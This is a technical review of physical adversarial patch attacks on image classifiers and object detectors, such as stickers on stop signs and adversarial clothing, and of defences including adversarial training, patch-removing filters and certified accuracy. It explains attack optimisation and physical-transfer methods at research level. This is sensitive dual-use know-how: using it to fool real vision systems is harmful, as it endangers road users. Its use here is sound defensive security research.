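# Defending machine vision against physical adversarial patches: training the model or redesigning the object

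## Physical patch attacks and how defences are scored

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of a scene, usually a printed sticker or a painted area, whose appearance an attacker has chosen freely to cause a recognition error in a machine-vision system that works well on ordinary scenes. The attacker changes only the scene, so he needs no access to the camera or the computer during the attack. Traffic signs are a common test case because driving software depends on them and anyone can reach one to attach a sticker. A defender can change either the model that reads the sign or the sign itself.

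### What a patch does to a classifier and to a detector

An image classifier takes a whole picture, scores every label on a fixed list and outputs the label with the highest score. An object detector takes a picture, such as a street scene, and outputs a list of detected objects, which can be any length. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) represents each entry on that list as a triple: a box around part of the picture, a class label and a confidence score.

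A classifier always gives some label, so a patch only has to make a wrong label score higher than the right one. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a single sticker that worked in almost any scene. In one test, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was placed on the table, with the banana still there, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The researchers believe this happens because training photographs often contain several things but carry only one label, so the network learns to pick out the most salient item, and a patch can be more salient than any real object.

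A patch can make a detector miss an object, by lowering the object's confidence score, or report objects that do not exist. Comparing optimised patches with plain or random ones helps separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of simply covering part of the object. The comparisons here use average precision (AP), a score that combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. In digital tests by Zhu and colleagues, three detectors averaged 54.2% with a plain grey patch on the objects, 50.5% with a white one and 28.3% with the optimised one, so the pattern mattered a great deal. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), a detector of cars in aerial images scored 56.2% without patches, 20.0% with a random pattern on the car roof and 6.0% with an optimised one. Woo and Lee attribute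 the loss mainly to the optimised patterns, but on these figures the random pattern was enough to cause about 36 of the 50 points lost.

### The attack as an optimisation

Let x be the image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Let M be a mask of the same size, equal to 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else, and let δ hold the patch's colours. The patched image is

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·δ

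where the dot multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the original pixel survives untouched. Inside it, the original disappears and δ takes its place. The attacker then looks for the patch that makes the model f do as badly as possible on the true label y:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over δ and over the permitted masks M

Here L is the loss, which training normally reduces. It is large when the model gives the true label a low score. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer raises that label's score instead.

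M is much more tightly constrained than δ. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) allows one square covering 2.4% of the image, which is a 5 by 5 block in a 32 by 32 pixel image. Other work allows around 5%. The content δ can take any values that are valid colours.

In most earlier research on fooling neural networks, the attacker adds faint noise to the whole image, x′ = x + δ, and may change every pixel by up to a small amount ε. This is a sensible model of someone who controls the image file, but a poor one of someone with a sticker, who cannot change the sky behind a stop sign. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, call whole-image changes unrealistic for physical attacks for roughly this reason, and *DPatch* (2018), an early attack on detectors, raises the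 same objection to using noise against real cameras. The camera's sensor may also fail to register very small colour changes.

The difference also matters to a defender. Faint noise changes every pixel slightly, whereas a 2.4% patch leaves more than 97% of the pixels untouched and can change the rest to anything. Discarding the suspicious part of the image is therefore a reasonable defence against a patch but a hopeless one against noise. A defence that works against noise may not work against patches either. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) knew of no defence that protects a model against both.

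### From the printer to the camera

The formula pastes δ directly into the image, but a real patch must be printed and then captured by a camera. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, distinguish physical attacks from digital ones by these two steps, manufacture and re-sampling. Printing shifts the colours, and the camera's distance and angle and the lighting vary from one image to the next. A pattern tuned to one exact grid of pixels often stops working after small changes of this kind, which for a while seemed reassuring for anyone running a vision system outdoors.

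Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, removed most of that comfort. They put the variation inside the optimisation. Instead of one image, the attacker considers a whole distribution T of random transformations t (changes of scale, rotation, brightness, colour error) and looks for a pattern that does well on average:

maximise E[L(f(x′ₜ), y)] over δ, with t drawn at random from T

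where x′ₜ is the patched image after transformation t and E stands for the average. T is only an approximation of the real world, but it turned out to be good enough. The team 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern found this way and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints; the classifier output "rifle" for 82 of the photographs and "turtle" for 2. Brown and colleagues average over backgrounds and positions too, which is why their sticker needs no knowledge of the scene. Generality has a price. The wider the range of conditions, the larger the change the attacker needs, and a patch that must work in any scene has to be much bigger than one made for a single photograph.

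Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) connected physical patch attacks to road safety in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, which appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2018. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every image from their stationary tests and in 84.8% of the sampled frames from a moving car.

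Retellings of those figures tend to omit that the team cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. The cropping was needed because the target was a classifier. When the team used a partly random crop instead, an average of 70% of images got the intended wrong label, though 90% still got some wrong label. The car also never went faster than 20 miles per hour.

Eykholt and colleagues trained their classifiers on two datasets that come up constantly in this field. LISA holds photographs of US signs of 47 types, so unevenly distributed that the team kept only the 17 most common. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, covers 43 classes; the version Saxena and colleagues use has 26,640 training images and 12,630 test images. (The 2018 "German" classifier was slightly less German than its name. The team had no German stop sign to put stickers on, so they swapped US ones into the data.)

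In most experiments on these datasets, the experimenter pastes the patch into a stored photograph instead of printing it, and the results can be misleading. In Woo and Lee's on-screen tests, the strongest attack was a set of strips laid around the car, which cut the detector's confidence by 85.5%, compared with 72.6% for a patch on the roof. In their street test, the roof patch was stronger. The printed roof patch left between 20% and 34% of the original confidence, while the strips left 43% in one case and 75% in another.

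*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale test of academic attacks on commercial sign recognition. Some attacks worked 100% of the time against certain functions, but overall success rates were much lower than the academic literature suggests. The paper gives one possible reason, a "spatial memorization" design that many commercial systems share.

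### Threat models

A claim that a model resists patches means little without a threat model, which states the attacks a defence is meant to withstand. For patches, it covers their size, shape, number and position, and what the attacker knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, no experiment could show a defence to be wrong. They also say that an attack must stay within the threat model to disprove a defence's claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand patches of up to 2% of the image, fooling it with a 10% patch does not disprove that claim, though the result is useful and may show that the defence has little practical value.

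Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights. Security engineers have long assumed that a method will leak, and Carlini and colleagues apply the same principle to defences. They allow a defence to keep a small, replaceable secret, such as fresh random numbers, but not to hide its algorithm. Eykholt and colleagues add that an attacker could get a close copy of a car's model by reverse-engineering the vehicle.

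An attacker can know the model without targeting the defence. An adaptive attack is built with knowledge of the defence and designed to defeat it, and whether the experimenters ran one is probably the most important thing to check in any paper in this area. Chiang and colleagues re-tested a defence that dims the parts of an image where neighbouring pixels change sharply, as they tend to inside a patch. With a patch covering about 2% of the picture, the defended classifier got 78% of images right against an attack that ignored the dimming, but the same classifier got 14% right when the attack took the dimming into account.

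### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Three percentages recur in this literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the model classifies correctly with the defence switched off. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with a proof that no patch in the threat model can change the model's correct prediction.

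The last two are easy to confuse, so here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a model is tested on 100 photographs of signs, and the threat model allows one square patch, covering up to 2% of the image, placed anywhere. Without an attack, the model gets 97 right with the defence off and 95 with it on, so the defence lowers clean accuracy from 97% to 95%. Under a standard attack, the defended model gets 80 right, so its robust accuracy is 80%. An adaptive attack then causes errors on 20 of those 80, and a third attack that tries more patch positions causes errors on another five. The model gets only 55 photographs right under all three attacks, so its robust accuracy is now 55%.

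The system's score fell from 80 to 55 even though the system itself did not change. Robust accuracy is an upper estimate of what the system can withstand, because a different attack might still succeed where the tested one failed.

Suppose the defence also comes with a proof procedure, which succeeds on 40 of the photographs. All 40 must be among the 55 survivors, or there is a mistake in the proof or the code. The worst possible attack within the threat model therefore leaves between 40 and 55 correct answers. Better attacks can lower the 55 and better proofs can raise the 40, but the 40 can never exceed the 55. Whether an attack could succeed on the other 15 survivors is unknown. The 40 is a lower bound only for this threat model, and the proof does not apply if the attacker uses two patches, or one of 4%. Within those limits the guarantee is permanent, and *(De)Randomized Smoothing for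 Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) stresses that it covers future attackers.

In practice, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be wider than that. Saxena and colleagues' best model classifies 97.9% of 2,000 clean GTSRB images correctly without the defence. With the defence, it gets 93.7% right when there is no attack and 85.7% under the patches they tried, and they can certify 60.0%. That leaves about 500 images for which nobody knows whether a successful patch exists. The 85.7% is also a generous estimate, because the team designed its patches against the undefended model and tried only one random position per image.

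Robust accuracy and certified accuracy are also not interchangeable when comparing models. Within one family of certified models, *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) found that robust accuracy closely followed clean accuracy but did not follow certified accuracy. The model with the best accuracy under attack may therefore not be the one with the best guarantee.

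### Changing the model, the object, or both

In the expression L(f(x′), y), the attacker controls δ and, within limits, M. The defender can change the model f and the object shown in x. Nearly all work so far has focused on f, by training the model on attacked images, removing the patch before recognition, or using an inference rule with a provable guarantee. Researchers have mostly treated the object as fixed.

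A public authority decides what a traffic sign looks like, so a defence need not treat the sign's appearance as fixed. Shua and colleagues start from this observation and alter the symbols and colours in the sign standard, while *RED* (2024) redesigns the backgrounds of road signs. Redesigning the sign can be combined with training the model, and Shua and colleagues also train their model on attacked images. The remaining questions are how much robustness each change adds, against which attackers, and whether making both changes adds more than the better one alone.

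## Training the model on patched images

Adversarial training changes only the model. During training, the defender attacks the model with patches and trains it on the attacked images with their correct labels, so that patches of that kind cause fewer errors later.

The reasons for training a model on patched images are largely practical. It doesn't require changes to physical objects, such as repainting signs. The trained model has the same structure as an ordinary one, so it processes images just as quickly, which matters for a detector that has to keep up with a camera. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, prefer training because removing patches first or proving a prediction safe adds computation to every image.

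An adversarially trained model also has no separate filter for an attacker to get past. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared an adversarially trained person detector with ten defences of other kinds, most of which filter the image or the model's internal signals. All the tests used adaptive attacks. Against an adversarial pattern printed all over a person's clothes, the trained detector scored an AP of 60.2%, while the best of the ten scored 6.0%. This comparison is a little unfair to the other defences, which were mostly designed for patches rather than clothing. Against an ordinary patch the gap was smaller, with 77.6% for the trained detector and 64.4% for the best of the others.

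### The objective and one training step

The attacker's problem was to maximise L(f(x′), y), the model's loss on a patched image. Adversarial training puts that problem inside the defender's own. Let θ stand for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The defender wants to

minimise E[ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ] over θ, where the maximum runs over δ and the permitted masks M

and E is the average over the training images. The inner maximum finds, for each image, the patch that does the most damage to the current model. The outer minimum finds weights for which even that patch does little damage.

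Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, add a second term, the ordinary loss E[L(f_θ(x), y)] on clean images, so that the model stays accurate when there is no patch. One step of their training goes like this. The program takes 100 labelled images and leaves 50 of them alone. On each of the other 50 it pastes a small square of random colours. It then runs the model and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch, which shows, for every colour value in the square, whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. It moves every value a small distance α in the harmful direction and cuts off anything that is no longer a valid colour:

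δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇L), 0, 1)

This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it increases the loss. After 25 repetitions, the square has become a patch fitted to that image and to the current model. The program then holds the patches fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss on all 100 images. For the next batch it starts again from random squares, because the weights have changed and the old patches may no longer work.

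The search takes a lot of compute because it runs the model 25 times on each patched image before the run that does the training. PGD finds a damaging patch, but not necessarily the most damaging one, so the training minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss. Much of the work on this method has tried to make the search find more damaging patches or use less compute.

### Better searches for the worst patch

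Adversarial training was already a standard defence against faint noise when Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that noise-trained models mostly fail to withstand physical attacks. They simulated the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues on 40 photographs of stop signs and optimised the stickers for 1,000 steps. The undefended classifier got 25% of the signs right and the best noise-trained one got 42.5%. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer, reached 62.5%. The same defences worked much better against the noise they were meant for, so Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to the mismatch between noise and stickers.

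Defence against Occlusion Attacks (DOA) trains the model on images in which an attacker has placed one rectangle of fixed size, anywhere and with any content. Running projected gradient descent (PGD) at every possible position would take far too long, so DOA first slides a plain grey rectangle over the image to find where it raises the loss most, then runs PGD only at that position to fill in the content. Moving the rectangle two pixels at a time over a 32-by-32-pixel sign image gives at most 256 positions to try. A faster version computes the gradient of the loss once on the unpatched image, adds up the squared gradient values inside each possible rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only at the ten positions with the highest totals. Both versions assume that the position where a grey rectangle raises the loss most is also a damaging position for an optimised one, which is plausible but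 need not hold.

With a 7 by 7 rectangle, about 5% of the image, the DOA classifier got 90.5% of the attacked stop signs right, and the version trained with a faster search got 84%. Clean accuracy on the full set of US signs fell from 98.7% to 92.5%, or to 95.8% with the faster search. The 90.5% is the best result from sixteen settings that Wu and colleagues tried, the worst of which scored 71%, and longer searches did not reliably give better models. The test used only 40 signs, so the exact figure is uncertain, though the improvement over 25% is secure.

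The model had not trained on this attack, which used several small stickers instead of one rectangle. Wu and colleagues also found DOA far better than the noise-based defences when the attacker wore adversarial eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. They trained a face classifier with a rectangle covering about 10% of the image and then attacked it with increasingly large square patches. Its accuracy was 97.8% when the patch covered 10% of the image and 81.2% at 20%, but only 24.2% at 25%, so protection extended to about twice the area used in training. The undefended classifier's accuracy was already down to 41.2% at 10%.

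Wu and colleagues choose the patch's position before its content, while Rao and colleagues optimize both together. After each PGD step, they try shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keep whichever shift raises the loss most. A faster variant tries a single random direction. The patches are 8 by 8 pixels, 6.25% of the image, and must stay off the central 10 by 10 pixels so that they don't just hide the object.

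On GTSRB, the German sign dataset, an ordinary classifier had a robust accuracy of 1.2% under Rao and colleagues' strongest attack, compared with 89.6% for one trained with the variant that needs less computation. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, training with full location search raised robust accuracy from 0% to 54.9%. Neither trained model lost any clean accuracy. Training on faint noise usually lowers clean accuracy, and Rao and colleagues suspect that patches differ because a patched image is so far from a clean one that learning to handle it doesn't affect how the model handles clean images. DOA lost six points of clean accuracy on US signs, which suggests that patch training doesn't always preserve it.

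The control experiments help to show which parts of the search matter. A sign classifier trained on patches of random colours reached 20.1% accuracy, so training on partly covered signs is not enough. One trained on optimised patches in a single fixed place reached 6.1% when the attacker could put the patch elsewhere. Training on optimised patches at random places gave 83.6%, most of the way to the best result.

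Searching for the position is less clearly worth the computation. Rao and colleagues allowed each method 50 runs of the model per training image. On signs, the single-direction search still did better than random positions, with 89.6% against 80.0%. On CIFAR10, random positions did better. The classifier trained that way, with all 50 runs used on the patch's content, reached 64.3%, against 54.9% for the full search, which takes much more computation.

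Robust accuracy also depends on how many steps the attack runs. A CIFAR10 classifier trained with patches at random positions, each optimized for 25 PGD steps, classified 83.6% of images correctly under a 10-step attack but 42.8% under the same attack with 1,000 steps.

These patches each fit a single image. An attacker with a printed sticker needs a universal patch, which works on many images. Finding one takes much more computation because the search has to average over the whole dataset. By the time the search finishes, training has already changed the model, so some earlier methods reused a fixed or rarely updated set of patches. Another method, universal adversarial training, kept one patch and updated it once at every training step.

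Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, keep a large pool instead. For a dataset of 200 classes they store 1,000 patches, each of which starts as a shrunken training photograph. Each patch has its own wrong label to aim for and its own step size, so that they do not all end up exploiting the same weakness. For every training image, the program draws five patches from the pool, picks the one with the highest loss, improves it with five PGD steps and trains the model on the result. It then moves the stored patch Ξ a quarter of the way towards the improved version ξ:

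Ξ ← 0.75·Ξ + 0.25·ξ

The pool follows the model through training, and each search starts from a patch that is already good.

Metzen and colleagues tested this on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, with patches covering 14% of the image. Under the worst of four attacks, the ordinary classifier got 2% right, the one trained with a single updated patch got 9%, and the one trained with the pool got 53%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 55% to 59%. Training with the pool took about two days on one graphics processor, compared with 11 hours for ordinary training, but only about an hour longer than plain adversarial training. The method also raised a traffic-light detector's AP under attack, averaged over classes, from 9% to 38%, close to the 41% it scored on clean images with or without the method.

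### Overfitting to the search

The main objection to adversarial training is that a model trains only on the patches its inner search produces, and may learn to resist those without learning to resist patches in general. The single-patch method in Metzen and colleagues' comparison is a clear example. Its training patch began as random colours. The model got 41% of images right against attacks that also began from random colours, but 9% against attacks that began from a shrunken photograph, with patches of the same size placed in the same way.

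The problem is worse for object detectors because every object in a picture may carry its own patch. A street scene with 20 people would need 20 searches at each training step. One shortcut is to make a library of patches in advance and paste them into the training images.

Such a library needs varied patches, but patches are slow to make. Lee and colleagues spent 49.4 hours producing a single patch against YOLOv5, a popular fast detector, in the usual way. Their method, Incremental Patch Generation (IPG), produced 25 patches in 112.6 hours, about 11 times as many per hour. It draws a random subset of about 550 images, giving every available image the same small chance of being included, and optimises the patch on that subset for 200 rounds. Then it draws a new subset and continues optimising the same patch. The resulting patches are individually slightly weaker, with an average attack success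 rate of 60.0% compared with 66.9% for the slow patch, but they affect the detector's internal features in more varied ways.

Lee and colleagues then trained the detector on a mixture of clean images and images carrying one of 50 IPG patches. Its AP on clean images fell only slightly, from 65.8% to 65.5%, and the success rate of the patches used in training fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. But when the team ran the attack again on the trained detector, the new patches succeeded 58.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement in inherent robustness, although it is a gain of only about three points. The detector had learned to resist the 50 training patches and random noise in the same place, but it had gained little resistance to new patches an attacker might make.

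On a stricter version of AP, their trained detector scored higher when the objects carried familiar patches (75.5%) than on clean images (46.8%), even though a patch covers part of an object and should make it harder to find. Unless the two sets of test images differed in difficulty, the detector had probably started to treat a familiar patch as evidence of an object. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) warn that this can happen when too many training objects carry patches, and they put patches on only a quarter of theirs.

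An obvious response to the IPG result is to retrain repeatedly on new patches. Bayer and colleagues tried this for five rounds with YOLOv10, a later detector in the same family, using people as the target. In each round they made patches against the current detector and retrained it on them. They tested the detector on patches made the same way but kept out of training, and measured how many more points of AP it lost to these than to plain grey squares.

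When each round used one new patch and discarded the old ones, the test patches lowered AP by 10 points on average and 16 at worst. Using three patches per round helped, but the detector then tended to become less robust to the previous round's patches as it learned the current ones. Keeping all the old patches in the training set prevented this. Later rounds tended to produce stronger detectors, and clean AP stayed between 0.58 and 0.59 in the single-patch runs. Bayer and colleagues still conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently.

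However, both experiments test a weaker version of the method than the objective describes, because they kept the patches fixed for a whole training run while the model changed. DOA, location search and the pool of patches all produce a new or updated patch at every step, which gives the model much less chance to memorise particular patches. A fairer test of the objection would train a detector that way, then use an attack unlike anything in its training.

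### PBCAT and attacks it never trained on

Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training (PBCAT), which Li and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, comes close to that test. The unfamiliar attacks are two kinds of clothing, both of which cover much more of a person than a patch does. AdvTexture repeats an adversarial pattern over a whole outfit so that it works from many angles, and AdvCaT makes the pattern look like ordinary camouflage.

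Training with bigger patches made the detector less robust. When Li and colleagues doubled the side length of the training patch, the detector's AP fell from 50.8% to 24.6% against AdvTexture, and from 78.3% to 63.4% even against an ordinary patch. They guess that a large patch destroys so much of the object that too little remains to learn from.

PBCAT instead combines a small strong change with a faint one over the whole image. For each object, with a probability of one half, the program picks a square near the middle of the object's box, with a side about 28% as long as the box's diagonal. The random position also keeps the patch from giving away where the box is. The program cuts the square into 64 cells, computes the average size of the gradient in each, and keeps the 32 cells with the largest values, where a change should hurt the model most. The training image is

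x′ = x + M·δₚ + δ_g

where M is 1 in the chosen cells and 0 elsewhere. The local change δₚ can shift a pixel by up to 64/255 of the full colour range and the global noise δ_g by up to 4/255. Unlike the patch in the basic attack formula, δₚ is added to the picture and does not replace it, and it can shift a pixel by only a quarter of the range. The training patches are therefore milder than a real sticker.

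The argument that this defence carries over to adversarial clothing depends on the global noise. A texture could appear anywhere on a person, and the noise disturbs every part of the image during training. The noise is faint enough that the person stays recognisable and the model can still learn from the image.

To save computing time, Li and colleagues use an existing method called free adversarial training. A single pass computes how to adjust both the model's weights and the patch's pixels, however many objects the picture contains. The program repeats each batch eight times, improving the patch and the model together, and goes through the dataset correspondingly fewer times. Training their main detector took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for training on noise alone.

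The main detector was Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage design, trained on everyday photographs. The table gives its AP for people under attacks optimised against each model after training. In these tests, a detection counts if the area shared by its box and the true box is at least half of their combined area.

| Training images | Printed patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
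| Faint noise | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Square patches | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Selected cells and faint noise (PBCAT) | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Li and colleagues give 63.3% instead of 60.2% in two of their comparisons, without explanation. On clean images, AP fell only slightly for photographs of pedestrians, from 96.2% to 95.4%, and rose from 86.4% to 92.5% for the computer-generated scenes used in the clothing tests.

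This result answers the objection, because the detector had never trained on adversarial clothing and still found most of the people, even though the attacker had optimised the clothing against that very detector. But the table also supports part of the objection. Training on square patches alone gave no protection against clothing or printed patches, possibly because the training patches were so mild. Training on faint noise alone did far better against all three attacks, even though no physical attacker would use such noise.

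The reason the full combination works is less clear. Training with both square patches and noise left the detector weaker against both kinds of clothing than training with noise alone, although the noise-only model came from earlier work, so the comparison may not be exact. Choosing cells by gradient more than made up the loss. When Li and colleagues picked the cells at random, AP was 14.2% against AdvTexture and 47.0% against AdvCaT, so breaking up the square explains part of the gain on only one of the two textures.

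Results on other detectors were less consistent. FCOS, which finds objects in a single stage, reached 55.1% against AdvTexture but 26.0% against AdvCaT. DN-DETR, which uses a transformer, reached 16.8% against AdvTexture and 56.8% against AdvCaT. Against printed patches, PBCAT raised DN-DETR from 2.4% to 56.3% but FCOS only from 53.9% to 58.0%.

Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family because they consider it essential to start from an adversarially trained backbone (the part of a detector that turns pixels into features), and nobody had published one for YOLO. The discouraging results from IPG and from repeated retraining come from YOLO detectors and the encouraging ones come from other designs, so it is not yet clear how much of the difference is due to the training method.

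Li and colleagues also ran their Faster R-CNN on four videos of people wearing the two kinds of clothing, which the clothing's designers had supplied. It found the wearers in most frames, while the standard detector often missed them. The paper gives no frame counts, and the clothes were presumably made to fool other detectors.

Another doubt is that Li and colleagues may have used the clothing attacks to choose the model's settings, even though the model was not trained on them. They compared settings by their scores on the same two textures, and the settings they adopted are the ones that did best on AdvTexture. The AdvTexture score depends heavily on these settings. It drops from 60.2% to 19.0% if the program keeps 70% of the cells instead of half, and to 20.4% if each cell is a single pixel.

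## Finding and removing the patch before recognition

A defender can also leave the recogniser unchanged and clean the images it receives. A separate program, the filter, looks for a region that might be a patch, covers or repaints it, and passes the image to the recogniser. *DiffPAD* (2025) describes one such filter and gives the main reason for using one, which is that nobody has to retrain the recogniser. Adversarial training must be repeated for each detector, and PBCAT protected some detector designs much better than others. A filter can go in front of any detector, including one that its owner bought and cannot retrain.

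The filter receives the patched image x′, estimates where the patch lies, and hands on

x̂ = (1 − M̂)·x′ + M̂·c

where M̂ is the estimated mask and c is the replacement, which may be plain black, plain grey or an invented piece of background. If M̂ covers the whole patch, none of the attacker's pixels reach the recogniser, whatever colours he chose. The recogniser only has to identify an object with a piece missing. A filter can fail by leaving part of the patch visible or by covering ordinary parts of the scene, and one that catches more patches will usually cover more of the scene too.

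### How filters recognise a patch

In *Segment and Complete* (2021), Liu, Levine and colleagues train a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel in an image, to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. Its training includes patches aimed at the U-Net itself, which should make it harder to fool. The marked area may have holes or ragged edges, so a second step extends it to a complete patch shape. The filter, called SAC, then masks that shape and passes the rest of the image to the unchanged detector.

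SAC depends on its training examples, which were patches that look like coloured noise. In *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), Lin, Chu and colleagues used an image generator to make patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog. These patches got past SAC, and the team suspects SAC's training data is the reason.

*PAD* (2024), by Jing, Wang and colleagues, finds patches without using examples, by relying on two properties that a patch should have whatever it looks like. One is semantic independence, meaning the patch's content is unrelated to its surroundings. The other is spatial heterogeneity, meaning the patch differs in image quality from the rest of the picture because the attacker made it separately. PAD maps both properties across the image and combines the maps. It then outlines the suspicious area with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general program for dividing pictures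 into regions, and fills that area with black. On clean images, PAD changed the AP of three detectors by less than half a point each.

DIFFender and NutNet each use a model of what ordinary images look like and treat whatever doesn't fit as a patch. DIFFender, by Kang, Dong and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. One text prompt guides the model in locating the patch, and another in repainting the area.

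NutNet, by Lin, Zhao and colleagues, cuts an image into blocks and rebuilds each one with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is deliberately trained to rebuild only ordinary image content well, so a block that differs greatly from the original after rebuilding probably contains part of a patch. NutNet covers those blocks in grey.

### APEX: searching inside faint detections

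Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, argue that filters like PAD miss small or well-blended patches because the rest of the image makes the patch's signal hard to detect. Their filter, APEX, therefore crops the image to the object detector's boxes before searching for a patch. It lowers the detector's minimum confidence from the usual 0.5 or so to 0.1, because attacks usually push a person's score below the normal threshold but not close to zero. At 0.1, YOLOv3 found 97% of the people in one dataset but only 81% in another, and APEX could miss a patch on a person outside every box.

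APEX blurs each crop, because natural texture fades under blurring while a patch's blocks of colour tend to survive. It then compares neighbouring blocks P and Q by their mutual information:

MI(P, Q) = Σ p(u,v) · log[ p(u,v) / (p(u)·p(v)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of brightness values u and v. p(u,v) is the share of positions where P has brightness u and Q has brightness v, while p(u) and p(v) are the corresponding shares for P and Q separately. The result is zero when the brightness of one block gives no information about the other. Neighbouring parts of a natural scene are usually related, so a sharp drop in the result suggests a patch.

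Another map marks where edges abruptly change direction or strength. APEX averages the two maps, keeps the highest 15% of values, and uses SAM to propose candidate regions. It treats a region as a patch if more than 70% of the region lies within the area kept from the averaged map. An existing repainting model then fills in the patch area.

Wang, Ni and colleagues tested APEX and five older defences on five detectors and eight attacks. APEX had the highest AP in 37 of the 40 combinations. Its lead over PAD was small against noise-like patches and much larger against natural-looking ones. For YOLOv3 under a standard noise-like attack, AP was 38.5% without a defence, 88.2% with PAD and 90.2% with APEX. Under a natural-looking patch, the corresponding figures were 15.7%, 60.2% and 76.8%.

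The team also printed a 28 cm patch for volunteers to wear. It fooled the undefended detectors only 19% to 30% of the time, and APEX reduced this to between 1% and 4%. Jedi, an older filter that looks for irregular pixel values, did almost as well.

APEX is much too slow for a car, taking 7 to 9 seconds per image on one professional graphics processor. Using eight processors cut the average to 1.2 seconds, but they worked on different images in parallel, which presumably doesn't shorten the wait for any single image.

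### SATED: asking whether a region belongs in the scene

Jing and Wang, who helped develop PAD, later criticised filters, including PAD, for erasing too much. In *False Positives Matter* (2026), they and their colleagues counted the pixels that each filter removed by mistake. Against one natural-looking patch, 59% of the pixels that PAD removed did not belong to the patch, and 93% of the images had noticeable damage. Some filters erased faces and shop windows. A pedestrian-detection score may not fall when this happens, because the detector can still find a person whose face has been erased.

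The team's newer filter, SATED, gives the image to a multimodal language model, which can process both pictures and text. The prompt describes a patch as a limited area whose content and style don't fit the scene, placed there to mislead a vision system. The model scans the image for candidates, then checks how each one relates to its surroundings. If it finds a connection, it checks again whether the region is a patch. It outputs an explanation, the location of each patch and an instruction for repainting. A newer version of SAM draws the exact outline, and an image generator repaints the area as instructed.

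With the same natural-looking patch, YOLOv8's AP was 68.5% without a defence, 70.7% with PAD and 90.6% with SATED. Only 0.5% of the pixels that SATED removed were removed by mistake. Across 11 patches, SATED's average AP was above 90% on each of three detectors, and it lowered AP on clean images by at most 0.3 points. Part of the gain comes from the repainting. Against another patch on YOLOv8, SATED scored 92.6% with its own repainting and 79.3% when the team filled the area with black instead.

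SATED also reduced the success rate of printed patches in APRICOT, a set of photographs of real scenes, from 8.0% to 2.3%. A version of SAC trained for that task lowered it to 2.2%. Jing and colleagues don't report a running time for SATED, which runs three large models on each image.

### Eleven defences on the same patches

APEX and SATED each did best in their own designers' tests. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) had no filter of their own to promote, so their comparison of earlier methods in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* is more neutral. They tested 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Eight of the attacks produced a patch for every detector, and the other five covered one or two detectors each, which gave 94 patches. The team pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs, making 94,000 images. Most of the patches hide people, but a few make a detector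 report people who aren't there.

Nine of the defences are filters, and the other two come with proofs. The table gives each filter's AP for people, with the clean-image scores taken from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. A filter's lowest score is its worst result across all combinations of detector and hiding attack. The last column gives the outcome of adaptive attacks.

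| Filter | What it looks for | No patch | Mean under attack | Lowest under attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7% | 30.7% | – | – |
| SAC | Pixels like those of its training patches | 92.7% | 60.9% | 20.6% | Easily bypassed |
| Adversarial YOLO | Patches, as an extra class of object | 92.7% | 63.1% | 26.6% | Weakened |
| NAPGuard | Patches, with a separate trained detector | 92.7% | 75.9% | 46.9% | Weakened |
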